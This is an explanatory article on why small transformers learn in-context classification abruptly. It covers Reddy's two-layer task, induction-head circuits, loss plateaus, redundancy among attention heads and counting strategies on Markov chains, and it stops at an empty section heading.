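# Why transformers learn to use context suddenly: plateaus and abrupt learning in in-context classification

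## What is the task, and what does the sudden switch look like?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to answer from examples in its current input, with no change to the network itself. A large language model that reads a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task, for instance, can often complete the next one. These models are built on transformers, a type of network that often acquires in-context learning abruptly. Training runs for a long time with little progress, and then within a short stretch the network goes from mostly wrong to almost always right. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026) notes a similarly abrupt change in language models, but these are hard to analyze, so much of the work on its cause uses very small transformers and artificial data. The central study, *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt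 learning* by the Princeton physicist Gautam Reddy (2024), trained a two-layer transformer to label items and traced what happened inside it when accuracy jumped.

### How a transformer works

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word, while in Reddy's task it is an item or a label. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The dot product of two vectors, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, measures how alike they are. For arrows of length one, it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

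Tokens exchange information through attention. The unit that does this is an attention head, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, explain it by the roles a token can play. The head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of weights, which gives a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The query vector stands for what the current token is looking for, the key vector for what a token offers as a match, and the value vector for what it passes on if the match succeeds. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query vector with the key vector of the token itself and of every earlier token. Each dot product is a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to 1, by raising the number e to each score and dividing by the total:

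attention weight on token j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all available tokens

Finally the head adds up the value vectors in these proportions. When three tokens all score 0, each gets a third of the attention. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and scores of 5, 0 and 0 put almost 99% on the first token. "Token A attends to token B" means that B's weight is large when the head updates A. (These attention weights are recalculated for every input. They are not the weights that training adjusts.)

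The network adds the head's output to the token's vector, so each token carries a running sum of its original vector and everything later layers have contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this sum as a communication channel. Because the vectors have many dimensions, one head can write information into some dimensions without disturbing the rest, and a head in a later layer can read it. A second layer can therefore do things a single layer cannot, because its heads work on tokens that already contain information from their neighbours.

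The network outputs a probability for each possible label. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so worse predictions have a higher loss. The loss is 0 if the network puts all its probability on the correct label, and ln 32, about 3.47, if it spreads its probability evenly over 32 labels.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each weight, the computer calculates how a slight increase would change the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent estimates this change from a small random batch of sequences at each step. The step size is the slope of the loss multiplied by a constant, the learning rate. Where the slope is close to zero, the weights barely move, so a network can stay in such a region for a long time even when a much better solution exists.

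### Two ways to the right label

Suppose a network has to fill in the last label of this sequence:

fox RED, owl BLUE, elm GREEN, owl ?

The answer is BLUE, and the network can get it in two ways. It can find the earlier owl in the sequence and copy the label that came after it, which is called in-context learning. Or, if owls have been BLUE in every training sequence, it can ignore the first six tokens and produce BLUE from an association stored in its weights during training, which is called in-weights learning, or memorising.

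"Learning" means two different things here. In-weights learning happens slowly during training, and each new fact requires further changes to the weights. In-context learning happens while the trained network processes a single input. Training has to produce the mechanism for in-context learning, but that mechanism then works on items that were not in the training data.

Both ways give the right answer on every sequence like the one above, so both can bring the loss to zero. The loss does not distinguish between them, and training accuracy does not show which one the network has used. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built a task around this ambiguity with images of handwritten characters. Reddy simplified that task until the data consisted of random vectors.

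### Reddy's task

A sequence in Reddy's task contains N items, each followed by its label, and then one more item whose label the network must predict:

x₁, ℓ₁, x₂, ℓ₂, …, x_N, ℓ_N, x_q, ?

The last item, x_q, is an input token called the query. It is distinct from the query vectors inside an attention head, but shares their name because it plays a similar role. With the default of eight pairs, a sequence has 17 tokens.

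The items belong to K classes. Each class has a centre μ, a vector of D = 63 random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/D, which makes its length close to 1. In so many dimensions two random vectors are nearly at right angles, so any two classes look almost unrelated. An item is a slightly blurred copy of its class's centre:

x = (μ + εη) / √(1 + ε²)

η is fresh random noise of the same kind as μ, and ε sets how much members of a class differ. The division keeps each item's length near 1. At the default, ε = 0.1, two items of the same class have a dot product of about 0.99, while the dot product of items from different classes is usually within about 0.13 of zero. This makes a match easy to recognise once the network compares the right pair of vectors.

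Before training, Reddy assigns every class to one of L labels. There are at least as many classes as labels, and usually far more. With 512 classes and 32 labels, for example, each label covers 16 classes on average. The labels are random vectors, like the class centres, so an item's label can't be inferred from its vector alone. A network that memorises therefore has to store each class's label separately.

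| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| N | item-label pairs in a sequence | 8 |
| L | possible labels | 32 |
| K | item classes in training | varies by experiment |
| ε | variation within a class | 0.1 |
| B | burstiness: how many of a sequence's N items come from the same class | varies by experiment |
| α | how unevenly the classes occur | 0 |

Burstiness, B, is the number of times each class in the context appears there. With B = 1, the eight items come from eight different classes, and one item matches the query's class. With B = 2, they come from four classes, and two items match. Reddy can also make only a fraction of the training sequences bursty and draw the classes in the rest independently, where the query usually has no matching example and the model can only classify it from memory. The exponent α controls how often each class occurs. The r-th most common class appears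 in proportion to 1/r^α, so at α = 0 all classes are equally common, and at α = 1 the tenth most common class appears a tenth as often as the first. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow the α = 1 pattern.

Another rule is that all labels present in a sequence occur equally often, so the network gains nothing by choosing the most frequent one.

Reddy appends 65 numbers to each token's 63 content numbers to mark its position. These are all zero except for a single 1. Each sequence starts at a random place among the 65 positions, so a rule such as "look at position 12" is of little use, while "look at the token just before this one" works wherever the sequence begins. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) adapts this setup, with four pairs per sequence, to a transformer designed as a transistor circuit.

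### The network and its training

Reddy's network has two attention layers with one head each, and a classifier on top. If uᵢ is the vector of token i at the input, the layers compute

vᵢ = uᵢ + V₁ Σⱼ p⁽¹⁾ᵢⱼ uⱼ

wᵢ = vᵢ + V₂ Σⱼ p⁽²⁾ᵢⱼ vⱼ

where the sums run over token i and all tokens before it, p⁽¹⁾ᵢⱼ and p⁽²⁾ᵢⱼ are the softmax attention weights of the first and second layer, and the matrices V₁ and V₂ produce the value vectors. The plus signs are the running sum described above. A full-size transformer also has a small feedforward network after each attention layer and many heads per layer. Reddy leaves these out, following the "attention-only" models that Elhage and colleagues had studied because their workings are easier to read.

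The classifier is a three-layer feedforward network that receives only the final vector of the query token. The query's own content reaches the classifier directly, through the running sum, so the classifier can memorise labels without attention. Information from the examples in the sequence can reach it only through the two attention heads, each of which can add information from earlier tokens to the query's vector. Reddy chose three layers because a shallower classifier could not memorise all the classes perfectly, so a failure to memorise would have been little evidence of which solution training tends to produce.

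Training uses stochastic gradient descent with batches of 128 sequences and a learning rate of 0.01, and deliberately omits the refinements that practitioners use to speed up the training of large models. Reddy ran every experiment six times, each time with different random starting weights and data. These repeats are called seeds.

### How to tell the two abilities apart

Since both kinds of learning succeed on the training data, Reddy measures them on test sequences in which only one of them can work.

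The test for in-weights learning draws the query and the eight items independently from the training classes. With 512 classes, the query's class appears among the eight items in fewer than 2% of sequences. A typical sequence is like "fox RED, elm GREEN, pig RED, owl ?", which the network can answer only if it has stored the label for owls.

The main test of in-context learning uses classes that did not exist during training. Reddy draws new centres, gives each new class one of the 32 existing labels at random, and includes B examples of the query's class in the sequence. The network has no stored association for these classes, so the test shows whether it can use the examples at all. A second test keeps the familiar classes but swaps their labels. The sequence might contain "owl RED" although owls were BLUE throughout training, and RED counts as correct. This test shows whether the network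 follows the examples or its memory when the two conflict.

Chan and colleagues tested their networks in much the same way. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) does too, on a task where a two-layer network completes pairs of tokens. But Chan and colleagues scored the network's outputs only for the two labels in the test sequence, so chance was one half, while Reddy counts all 32 labels, so chance is 1 in 32. A network that has learned to pick a label from the sequence, but not which one is correct, would score at chance under Chan and colleagues' method and clearly above chance under Reddy's.

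### The shape of the curve

Reddy's clearest example of that intermediate state comes from runs with 256 classes and B = 1, in which Reddy changed the training data so that all the items in 80% of the sequences came from new classes with random labels. Memorising is useless on those sequences, so the change favours the in-context solution and makes the network learn it sooner, which let Reddy run more experiments.

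At the start of training, accuracy on new classes is about 1/32, or 3%, the score from guessing at random among all the labels. It then rises slowly for a long time towards 1/8, or 12.5%, the score from guessing at random among the eight labels in the sequence. A network that guesses this way has a loss of ln 8, about 2.08, down from 3.47 at the start. Then accuracy jumps to nearly 100%. When Reddy aligned the six runs at the moment each one crossed 50%, their curves were very similar.

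Accuracy rises slowly during the plateau in this version of the task, and some authors would call it a slow phase instead. The slow rise depends on there being more labels than any one sequence contains, since the model can then improve by naming a label from the sequence. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, used a simpler variant with a one-layer network, 100 examples per sequence and only two labels. Naming a label from the sequence doesn't help in that variant, and accuracy on new items stayed at chance until it jumped, as in the version with more labels, this time to perfect.

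This sudden jump is odd because each step of gradient descent changes the weights only slightly. The learning rate and the distribution of sequences stay the same throughout training, so no change outside the network coincides with the jump. If every small improvement in the weights brought a similarly small improvement in the answers, accuracy would climb steadily from one in eight to nearly perfect. Why does it instead plateau, then rise almost all the way at once?

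## Which circuit appears when accuracy jumps?

When accuracy jumps in Reddy's networks, a circuit called an induction head appears. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one computation. This one finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies whatever came after it. Elhage and colleagues had described it in small language models in 2021. Strictly, "induction head" refers only to the second of the circuit's two attention heads, but people often use it for the whole circuit.

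### The four steps

Take the earlier example again:

fox RED, owl BLUE, elm GREEN, owl ?

Reddy breaks the in-context route to BLUE into four steps:

1. In the first layer, BLUE attends to the token just before it, which is the first owl. This is previous-token attention. It depends only on position, so it works the same way whatever the tokens are.
2. The first layer's value matrix writes the owl's content into BLUE's vector. The copy goes into dimensions that BLUE's own content does not occupy, which Reddy calls a buffer. BLUE's vector now contains both its own content and a record of what came before it.
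3. In the second layer, the query compares its own content with every token's buffer. Only BLUE's buffer contains an owl, so BLUE gets the highest score.
4. The second layer's value matrix copies BLUE's content into the query's vector, and the classifier turns that into a prediction of BLUE.

The first layer treats all the tokens alike, so after step 2 the sequence looks like this:

| Token | Content of its buffer | Matches the query? |
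|---|---|---|
| fox | fox | no |
| RED | fox | no |
| owl | RED | no |
| BLUE | owl | yes |
| elm | BLUE | no |
| GREEN | elm | no |
| owl (the query) | GREEN | no |

(The first token has only itself to attend to, so its buffer repeats its own content.)

BLUE's share of the attention in step 3 depends on the matching strength, the number that multiplies the dot product before the softmax. Suppose the dot product is 1 for BLUE's buffer and 0 for the other six. BLUE then gets about 31% of the attention at a matching strength of 1 and about 96% at 5.

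None of the steps depends on which label owls had during training, so if the sequence contained "owl RED", the circuit would return RED. For the same reason, it works equally well for new classes.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, count five steps instead of four. The extra step is routing, in which the second-layer head has to take its query vector from the query's own content, its key vectors from the buffers, and its value vectors from the labels' own content. The model has to learn this routing during training because the dimensions that serve as the buffer vary with the random starting weights.

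### Why it takes two layers

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that BLUE and the query have no information in common at the start. An attention score depends only on the two tokens it compares, and nothing in BLUE's original vector indicates that an owl came before it. A single layer could match the query with the first owl, but it would then copy that owl's content, which the query already has. One layer therefore has to copy the owl's content one place to the right, into the label BLUE, before a second layer can match the query with that label.

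A single layer can also solve the induction heads task if it is large enough. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) measure a network's size as the number of heads times the vector length times the bits of precision in each number. They prove that a one-layer network can solve the task only if its size grows at least in proportion to the sequence length. With two layers, the number of heads and the vector length can stay fixed, and the precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

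In their proof, Alice has a list of k labels, each 0 or 1, and Bob has a number that picks out one place in the list. Together they build a sequence of k item-label pairs in which only the item at Bob's place matches the query, so the correct answer is Alice's label at that place. The output of a one-layer network depends on a weighted average over the tokens, and Alice can calculate the labels' share of that average without knowing Bob's number. She sends it to Bob, who adds the items' share and gets the answer. Alice's message has to work for any of the k places, so it must contain at least k bits. The size of the network limits the length of the message, so the network has to grow with k.

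Eight pairs are too few for this limit to matter, so the theorem does not rule out a one-layer solution to Reddy's task. There is some evidence that one-layer transformers are also hard to train. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which Bietti and colleagues had difficulty training them on a version of the task but succeeded with two layers.

The need for a second layer disappears if each item arrives already joined to its label. In the one-layer network of Nguyen and Reddy, a single token contains both owl and BLUE, and the query is an owl with an empty space where the label would be. The head can compare the item parts and copy the label part, with no previous-token step. Nguyen and Reddy reduce this head to two adjustable numbers, β and w:

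output = w Σⱼ pⱼ ℓⱼ, where pⱼ = exp(β xⱼ·x_q) / Σₖ exp(β xₖ·x_q)

Here ℓⱼ is the label of pair j, either +1 or −1, β is the matching strength, and w sets how strongly the retrieved label affects the prediction. When β is 0, the head weights every example equally and returns the average label multiplied by w. With 100 examples in the sequence, β has to reach about 4.6 before the matching example gets half the attention.

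Accuracy jumps in this network as well. Whatever makes learning abrupt, then, it cannot be something that only happens with two layers of attention.

### Reddy's attention maps

To check for the two-layer circuit, Reddy plotted the attention weights for a randomly chosen sequence before and after the jump. Before the jump, tokens in the first layer spread their attention evenly, and the query's attention in the second layer had no clear pattern. After the jump, each token in the first layer attended to the token immediately before it, and the query in the second layer attended to the correct label. These are the patterns that steps 1 and 3 require.

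One sequence might be unusual, so Reddy also turned each pattern into a number and averaged it over 1,000 test sequences. A number that tracks how a circuit forms during training is called a progress measure. One measure is the first-layer attention from a token to the token before it, which is the matching item when the token is a label. The other is the second-layer attention from the query to the correct label.

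Both measures rise sharply when accuracy on new classes reaches 50%. With the six runs again aligned at that point, the curves are very similar from seed to seed.

Attention weights show only where information comes from, so neither measure covers the copying in steps 2 and 4. Muşat and colleagues checked the copying by reading the weights of a similar network with two layers and one head per layer. They multiplied its matrices to get the score for every possible combination of tokens and positions. In the first layer, each position attends to the previous one. The second layer searches through what the first layer retrieved, and the output layer produces the token that the second layer retrieved. Apart from some noise, the weights contain little else. Unlike an attention map, which describes a single sequence, this analysis describes what the network does on any sequence, because the same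 weights apply to every input.

### Many heads do the same job

It is easy to tell which head does what when each layer has only one. Singh and colleagues instead trained a two-layer network with eight heads per layer. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a query. The labels were drawn at random for each sequence, so memorising character-label pairs did not help. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, the score from guessing between the two labels shown, and then jumped to 99.99%.

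Each second-layer head's strength as an induction head was measured as its attention to the right label minus its attention to the wrong one. In the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", this is the attention from the last A to the 0 minus the attention from the last A to the 1. All eight heads developed some induction behaviour, but Head 3 developed it first and most strongly.

Singh and colleagues then switched off different heads in the trained network:

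| Second-layer heads left on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| all eight | 99.99% |
| all except one of the weaker heads | almost unchanged |
| all except Head 3 | about 98% |
| only Head 3 | about 98% |
| only Head 2 | about 75% |

Head 3 can do nearly the whole task alone, and so can the other seven heads together. Removing only one head at a time might have wrongly suggested that those seven do nothing and that Head 3 hardly matters.

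Removing one head at a time is misleading here because the heads' effects add up. Each head raises the score of the correct label, and accuracy depends only on whether that label scores highest. When eight heads have raised its score far above the others, removing one rarely changes which label scores highest. The loss is more sensitive because it also depends on how much probability the correct label gets. When Singh and colleagues started with Head 3 alone and switched on the others from strongest to weakest, the loss fell with every head they added. It also fell steadily when they left out Head 3 and started with the next strongest. Removing a head tests whether the network needs it, while leaving only that head on tests whether it is enough, and the results are very different when the heads are this redundant.

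The network doesn't need all eight heads to learn the task, either. Singh and colleagues retrained it with only one second-layer head on from the start, once for each head. Every head learned to solve the task almost perfectly, but accuracy jumped later than it did with all eight, so the extra heads seem to speed up learning.

The first layer is also redundant. Three of its heads attend to the previous token, and each can supply at least one of the strongest induction heads well enough for above-chance accuracy. The other five affect what the second layer copies. When Singh and colleagues held the second layer's attention weights fixed and removed those five heads, accuracy fell to 34%. When they removed the three previous-token heads instead, it stayed at 99.85%. This circuit is therefore more complicated than the four-step version, where the second layer copies the label's original content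 and the first layer only helps to find it.

Redundancy causes the same difficulty in language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads contribute heavily to producing "Mary". Removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of "Mary" by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

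The term "backup" suggests that these heads stay idle until something fails, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes this. It finds that some of the compensating heads already work against the main heads in the intact model. On this account, removing the main heads also removes what the others were counteracting, so performance falls less. Either way, the drop in performance after a removal can greatly understate how much the removed heads contributed.

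### Does the circuit cause the jump?

Reddy's two measures rise together with accuracy, but the timing alone doesn't show that what they measure causes the rise in accuracy.

The evidence that the induction head produces the correct answers is strong. The network has no stored labels for new classes, and information from the examples can reach the classifier only through the attention heads. Accuracy near 100% therefore requires heads that retrieve the right label, and the attention maps show the query attending to that label's token.

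We need more evidence to conclude that accuracy jumps when it does because this circuit forms. Previous-token attention might develop first and make matching possible, matching might come first, or both might depend on some other change in the network. We can't tell which from curves that rise together. Singh and colleagues criticise progress measures in general because a quantity can track learning without influencing it. Their clamping experiments test that influence directly by fixing parts of the circuit at their ideal values throughout training.

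A progress measure can also rise when a different circuit forms. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer networks on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. When training included few chains, the networks memorised them. Previous-token attention rose sharply in these networks too, but no induction head formed. Instead, the second layer spread its attention widely and averaged over pairs of neighbouring states, producing a summary of the sequence that identified the chain. Two second-layer measures distinguished this circuit from an induction head, which matches strongly and attends to fewer positions. In the memorising circuit, matching stayed weak and attention stayed spread out.

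Gibson and colleagues traced each circuit by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and recording how much the prediction changed. Redundancy could distort the results of this method as well, so it matters that they also ran the reverse test, keeping only the traced connections. With minor alterations, these networks kept much of their performance.

Muşat and colleagues provide the best evidence here that goes beyond timing. They built a simplified network that keeps each layer's output separate, and proved that, if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred directions, training changes only 19 independent quantities. In experiments, three of these ended up much larger than the rest: the strengths of previous-token attention, of matching, and of the readout that turns the retrieved label into a prediction. When they trained the network again with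 only those three free to change, the loss followed a very similar curve and dropped slightly earlier. In this simplified network, at least, the parts of the induction head are enough to produce the sudden drop.

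## What is the network learning during the plateau?

In Reddy's networks the induction head appears only at the end of the plateau, but by then the network has already learned which labels are possible answers. By guessing among the eight labels in the sequence, the network quadruples its accuracy without comparing the query with anything.

### Guessing among the labels in the sequence

Guessing evenly among the eight labels brings the loss down to ln 8, or 2.08. A network can do better only if it has information about which of the eight is correct.

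Reddy tracked this partial solution with two measures. One is the probability that the network predicts any label from the sequence, correct or not. Guessing evenly among all 32 labels would give 25%. The other is the total second-layer attention from the query to the eight labels, which would be 8/17, or 47%, if the query attended evenly to all 17 tokens. Both rise during the slow phase, before the two measures of the induction head rise.

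The query doesn't need to favour labels over items for this to work. If it attends evenly to everything, the second-layer head adds a seventeenth of each label's vector to the query's vector. The classifier then receives a faint mixture of the eight labels, and it only has to raise the scores of the labels in the mixture. The readout strength, ξ, sets how much it raises them. Reddy wrote down a simplified formula for the loss, and with the matching strength at zero it reduces to

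loss = ln(8 + 24 e^(−ξ/17))

The 8 is the number of labels in the sequence, and the 24 is the number of remaining labels. At ξ = 0 the loss is ln 32, or 3.47. It falls to 2.82 at ξ = 17 and 2.23 at ξ = 50. As ξ grows further, the loss approaches ln 8, and a better readout cannot take it any lower.

Reddy also tested whether the jump depends on the extra attention to labels, using a small model in which three adjustable numbers replaced the attention layers: the strength of previous-token attention, the matching strength, and a general preference for labels over items. When the preference for labels was fixed at zero, the measures of the induction head behaved as before and accuracy still jumped. So the extra attention to labels accompanies the slow phase, but the jump doesn't require it.

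The same kind of plateau appears at a different level in the task of Singh and colleagues. Each sequence shows two of five possible labels, so accuracy goes from 20% to 50% and the loss from ln 5 (1.61) to ln 2 (0.69). They note that the network splits its probability about equally between the two labels, instead of picking one at random and giving it nearly everything. Accuracy would be 50% either way, but putting 99% on one label at random and 1% on the other would give an average loss of about 2.31, which is worse than guessing evenly among all five.

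This partial solution is more than a weak induction head. Singh and colleagues cut the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output, leaving the second layer's attention and value vectors unchanged. In the fully trained network, accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%, but earlier in training the first-layer heads directly helped to lower the loss. They suggest that these heads may have used skip-trigrams, simple rules by which a token anywhere earlier in the sequence makes a particular output more likely. Such a rule needs only one layer and is enough to favour the labels that are present.

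### Single symbols first, then pairs

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) compared a network's predictions with those of several possible strategies throughout training. Its sequences are made of symbols generated by a Markov chain, usually with two or three possible symbols, rather than items and labels. Every sequence comes from a new chain with random transition probabilities, so the network has to estimate those probabilities from the sequence itself and can't rely on memorising particular chains.

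Edelman and colleagues give this example:

1 0 1 1 2 0 2 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 2 ?

| Strategy | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: treat all symbols alike | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Unigram: count how often each symbol has occurred | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Bigram: count what followed earlier 2s | 50% | 50% | 0% |

There are only two earlier 2s, one followed by 0 and the other by 1. Two observations are too few to rule out a third possibility, so the best strategy adds one to each count before dividing, which gives 40%, 40% and 20%. (The next symbol was in fact 0.)

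The network had two attention layers with one head each and used vectors of only 16 numbers. Its input sequences were 100 symbols long. Edelman and colleagues measured its error as the KL divergence between its predictions and the chain's true probabilities. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical.

At first the network gave every symbol about the same probability. The error then fell quickly to the level of the unigram strategy and hardly improved for a long time, until a second sharp drop brought it close to the lowest possible. Two different strategies could have the same error by coincidence, so Edelman and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions and those of each strategy. Throughout the plateau, the network's predictions were very close to the unigram strategy's. During the second drop,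 they moved away from those and towards the bigram strategy's.

The attention patterns changed at the same time. After the drop, each token in the first layer attended to the one before it. When the sequence ended in a 2, that last token attended in the second layer to every token that had followed an earlier 2. This is an induction head that averages over several matches instead of retrieving a single label. One-layer transformers never showed the second drop, even with ten times as much training.

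Training has more plateaus when the next symbol depends on more of the previous symbols. When it depended on the previous two, a network with three heads per layer went through four stages: uniform, unigram, bigram and finally trigram, which counts what followed earlier copies of the last two symbols. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, found the same pattern when the next symbol depended on the previous three. The plateaus in the loss matched the losses of the simpler counting strategies.

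Varre and colleagues also explain why training lingers at these strategies. The gradient for a weight averages the prediction error, combined with the weight's effect on the prediction, over sequences. Suppose the network predicts the unigram frequencies exactly. It may overestimate the probability of a 1 after a 2 and underestimate it after a 0, but these errors cancel over all the sequences from one chain. A small change to the weights that shifts the predictions in the same way after every symbol therefore doesn't improve them. If all small changes are like this, the gradient is zero, even though the predictions are far from the best possible.

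They prove that a simplified two-layer transformer has weight settings of this kind for each of the shorter counting strategies. The gradient there vanishes only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. In practice both are finite, so the gradient is very small but not zero, and training can eventually move on. The proof covers counting strategies on Markov chains and their close relatives, but not Reddy's labelling task.

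### Progress that the loss doesn't show

The network can also change internally while the loss stays flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied arithmetic and sorting-like tasks instead of in-context classification. In their main task, the network reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16. It has to copy the first, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, subtracting 17 if the sum is 17 or more. For an input that starts 3, 5, 14, 2, the correct output starts 3, 8, 2, 16.

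One experiment used a transformer with one layer and one head, and left out the softmax because other researchers had suggested that softmax itself causes plateaus. The network still had a plateau, though a shorter one than with softmax. During the plateau, the network got the first output right and the others mostly wrong. It also repeated itself more. Within about 50 training steps, the share of outputs identical to the next one rose to about 80%, compared with about 6% in correct answers.

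The vectors inside the network became similar too. Gopalani and Hu measured this with cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. The average similarity between the final vectors at different output positions, excluding the first, rose to about 0.95. The vectors were nearly parallel only after the attention layer, not before it. This suggests that the head was adding much the same information at every position, which would explain why the network gave the same answer so often.

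Meanwhile, the attention was improving. Gopalani and Hu calculated the share of attention that went to the numbers each output depends on. It rose gradually from near zero to about 0.8 over training, with a noticeable increase between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. Reddy's measures of the induction head, by contrast, stay low until the jump. The difference may come from the architecture, since attention in the one-layer network doesn't depend on an earlier attention layer.

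Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention was slowing the network's learning by changing its strength during training. Multiplying the attention to the relevant numbers by 10 from the start made the network learn faster, and the similarity peaked at about 0.6 instead of 0.95. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau longer. They also trained networks with some parts set to their final values from the start. With the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) and the attention pattern set this way, there was no significant plateau. With only the embeddings and output layer set, or only the feedforward network, the plateau remained. For this task, slow learning of attention is a cause of the plateau, and the repetition looks more like a symptom. The experiments did not suppress repetition separately, so it may also slow learning.

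Partial solutions vary a lot between tasks. When Gopalani and Hu trained a network to rearrange a list in a given order, it first learned to output the right numbers in the wrong order, much as Reddy's network finds the right set of labels before the right label. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a network to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. Before the sudden drop in loss, it copied the matrix and left the gaps unfilled.

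Gopalani and Hu also saw repetition and similar vectors in language models. In four Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the average similarity started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many of the outputs repeated a single token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 by step 600. These measurements show that large models go through a similar early state, but they don't link it to any particular ability that appears later.

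### Does the partial solution help or delay the jump?

The partial solution comes first in all these experiments, but it could be a step towards the full solution, an obstacle, or just something the network learns sooner because it is easier.

Edelman and colleagues tested this by changing the training data. In one set of chains, all symbols are equally common in the long run, so the unigram strategy is no better than uniform guessing. In another, the next symbol doesn't depend on the current one, so the unigram strategy is the best possible. A network trained only on the first set learned an induction head without a unigram plateau, and that induction head also worked well on ordinary chains.

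They then added sequences from the second set, so that these made up 25% of the training data. The chains had four symbols, and each comparison used ten seeds. For each seed, both networks saw the same sequences from the first set, and one also saw the added sequences. Despite the extra data, that network formed its induction head later, after more sequences from the first set, though it ended up with a slightly lower loss. In an earlier experiment with two symbols, Edelman and colleagues varied how useful the unigram strategy was, and the networks learned faster when it was less useful.

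This is good evidence that data favouring the simpler strategy can delay learning the better one. It is weaker evidence that the partial solution itself causes the delay, because the experiment changed the data and not the network. The added sequences may slow learning by pulling the weights in another direction at every step, whatever the network has learned so far.

Edelman and colleagues also analysed the first two steps of gradient descent in a simplified model whose weights start at zero. When the data contain both sets of chains, nearly all of the gradient in the first step comes from the sequences where the unigram strategy is best. That step gives the second layer a mixture of correct matching and even attention to everything. The even attention produces the unigram strategy, but the matching allows the first layer to start learning previous-token attention in the next step. The simple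 sequences therefore both help and hinder the model in this analysis, although their overall effect in the experiment with full transformers was a delay.

Reddy's results suggest the opposite. When there were only eight labels in total, guessing among those present gained nothing, and four of six runs failed to find the in-context solution. The results may disagree because the partial solutions have different amounts in common with the full one. Guessing among 32 labels trains the readout, which the induction head also needs. With four symbols, the network has much less of a readout to learn, and it later has to abandon the even attention behind the unigram strategy.

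## Why does the loss fall suddenly instead of gradually?

To explain why the loss falls suddenly after slow progress, Reddy replaced the network's attention layers with three adjustable numbers and then simplified the classifier. The resulting formula was short enough to analyse by hand.

### An induction head with three adjustable numbers

The two attention heads of the full network contain six matrices of 128 × 128 weights, about 98,000 numbers in all. In the reduced model, each token has one compartment for its own content, c, and another for its buffer, b, which starts empty. The first layer fills the buffer of token i with a weighted average of the contents of that token and all earlier ones:

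bᵢ = Σⱼ p⁽¹⁾ᵢⱼ cⱼ, where token j scores β₁ if it comes just before token i, and 0 otherwise

In the second layer, the query collects content from the whole sequence:

o = Σⱼ p⁽²⁾ⱼ cⱼ, where token j scores β (bⱼ · c_q), plus β₂ if it is a label

A softmax turns the scores into attention weights in both layers. β₁ is the strength of previous-token attention, β is the matching strength, and β₂ is a general preference for labels over items. The classifier is the same as in the full network and receives both the query's content, c_q, and the collected content, o.

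Much of the induction head is built into this model. The buffer's dimensions, what gets copied into it and what it is compared with are fixed in advance, so training only has to set the strength of each step. If learning were abrupt because training suddenly found this structure, this model should improve gradually.

When Reddy trained the simplified model in the same way as the full network, its accuracy also jumped, and the measures of the induction head and the partial solution followed curves similar to those in the full network. The jump came after a shorter slow phase, but the model still gradually learned to favour labels from the sequence.

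Reddy used this model to test whether either part of the slow phase, predicting labels from the sequence or attending to them, leads to the induction head. There were three hypotheses:

1. Learning to predict labels from the sequence makes the query attend to labels, and this attention leads to the induction head.
2. Attention to labels leads to the induction head, whatever produced that attention.
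3. Learning to predict labels from the sequence leads to the induction head without any extra attention to labels.

Accuracy still jumps with β₂ fixed at zero, so the first two hypotheses are wrong for the reduced model. They are probably wrong for the full network too, since the two models behave so similarly. The third hypothesis remains possible, and the frequent failures with only eight labels in total support it. Reddy also allows that the real cause could be something none of the measures track.

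The model with β₂ = 0 has only two adjustable parameters in its attention layers, both in the induction head. Changes in the training data shift it towards memorising or towards using the context, as they do in the full network.

### From the model to a formula

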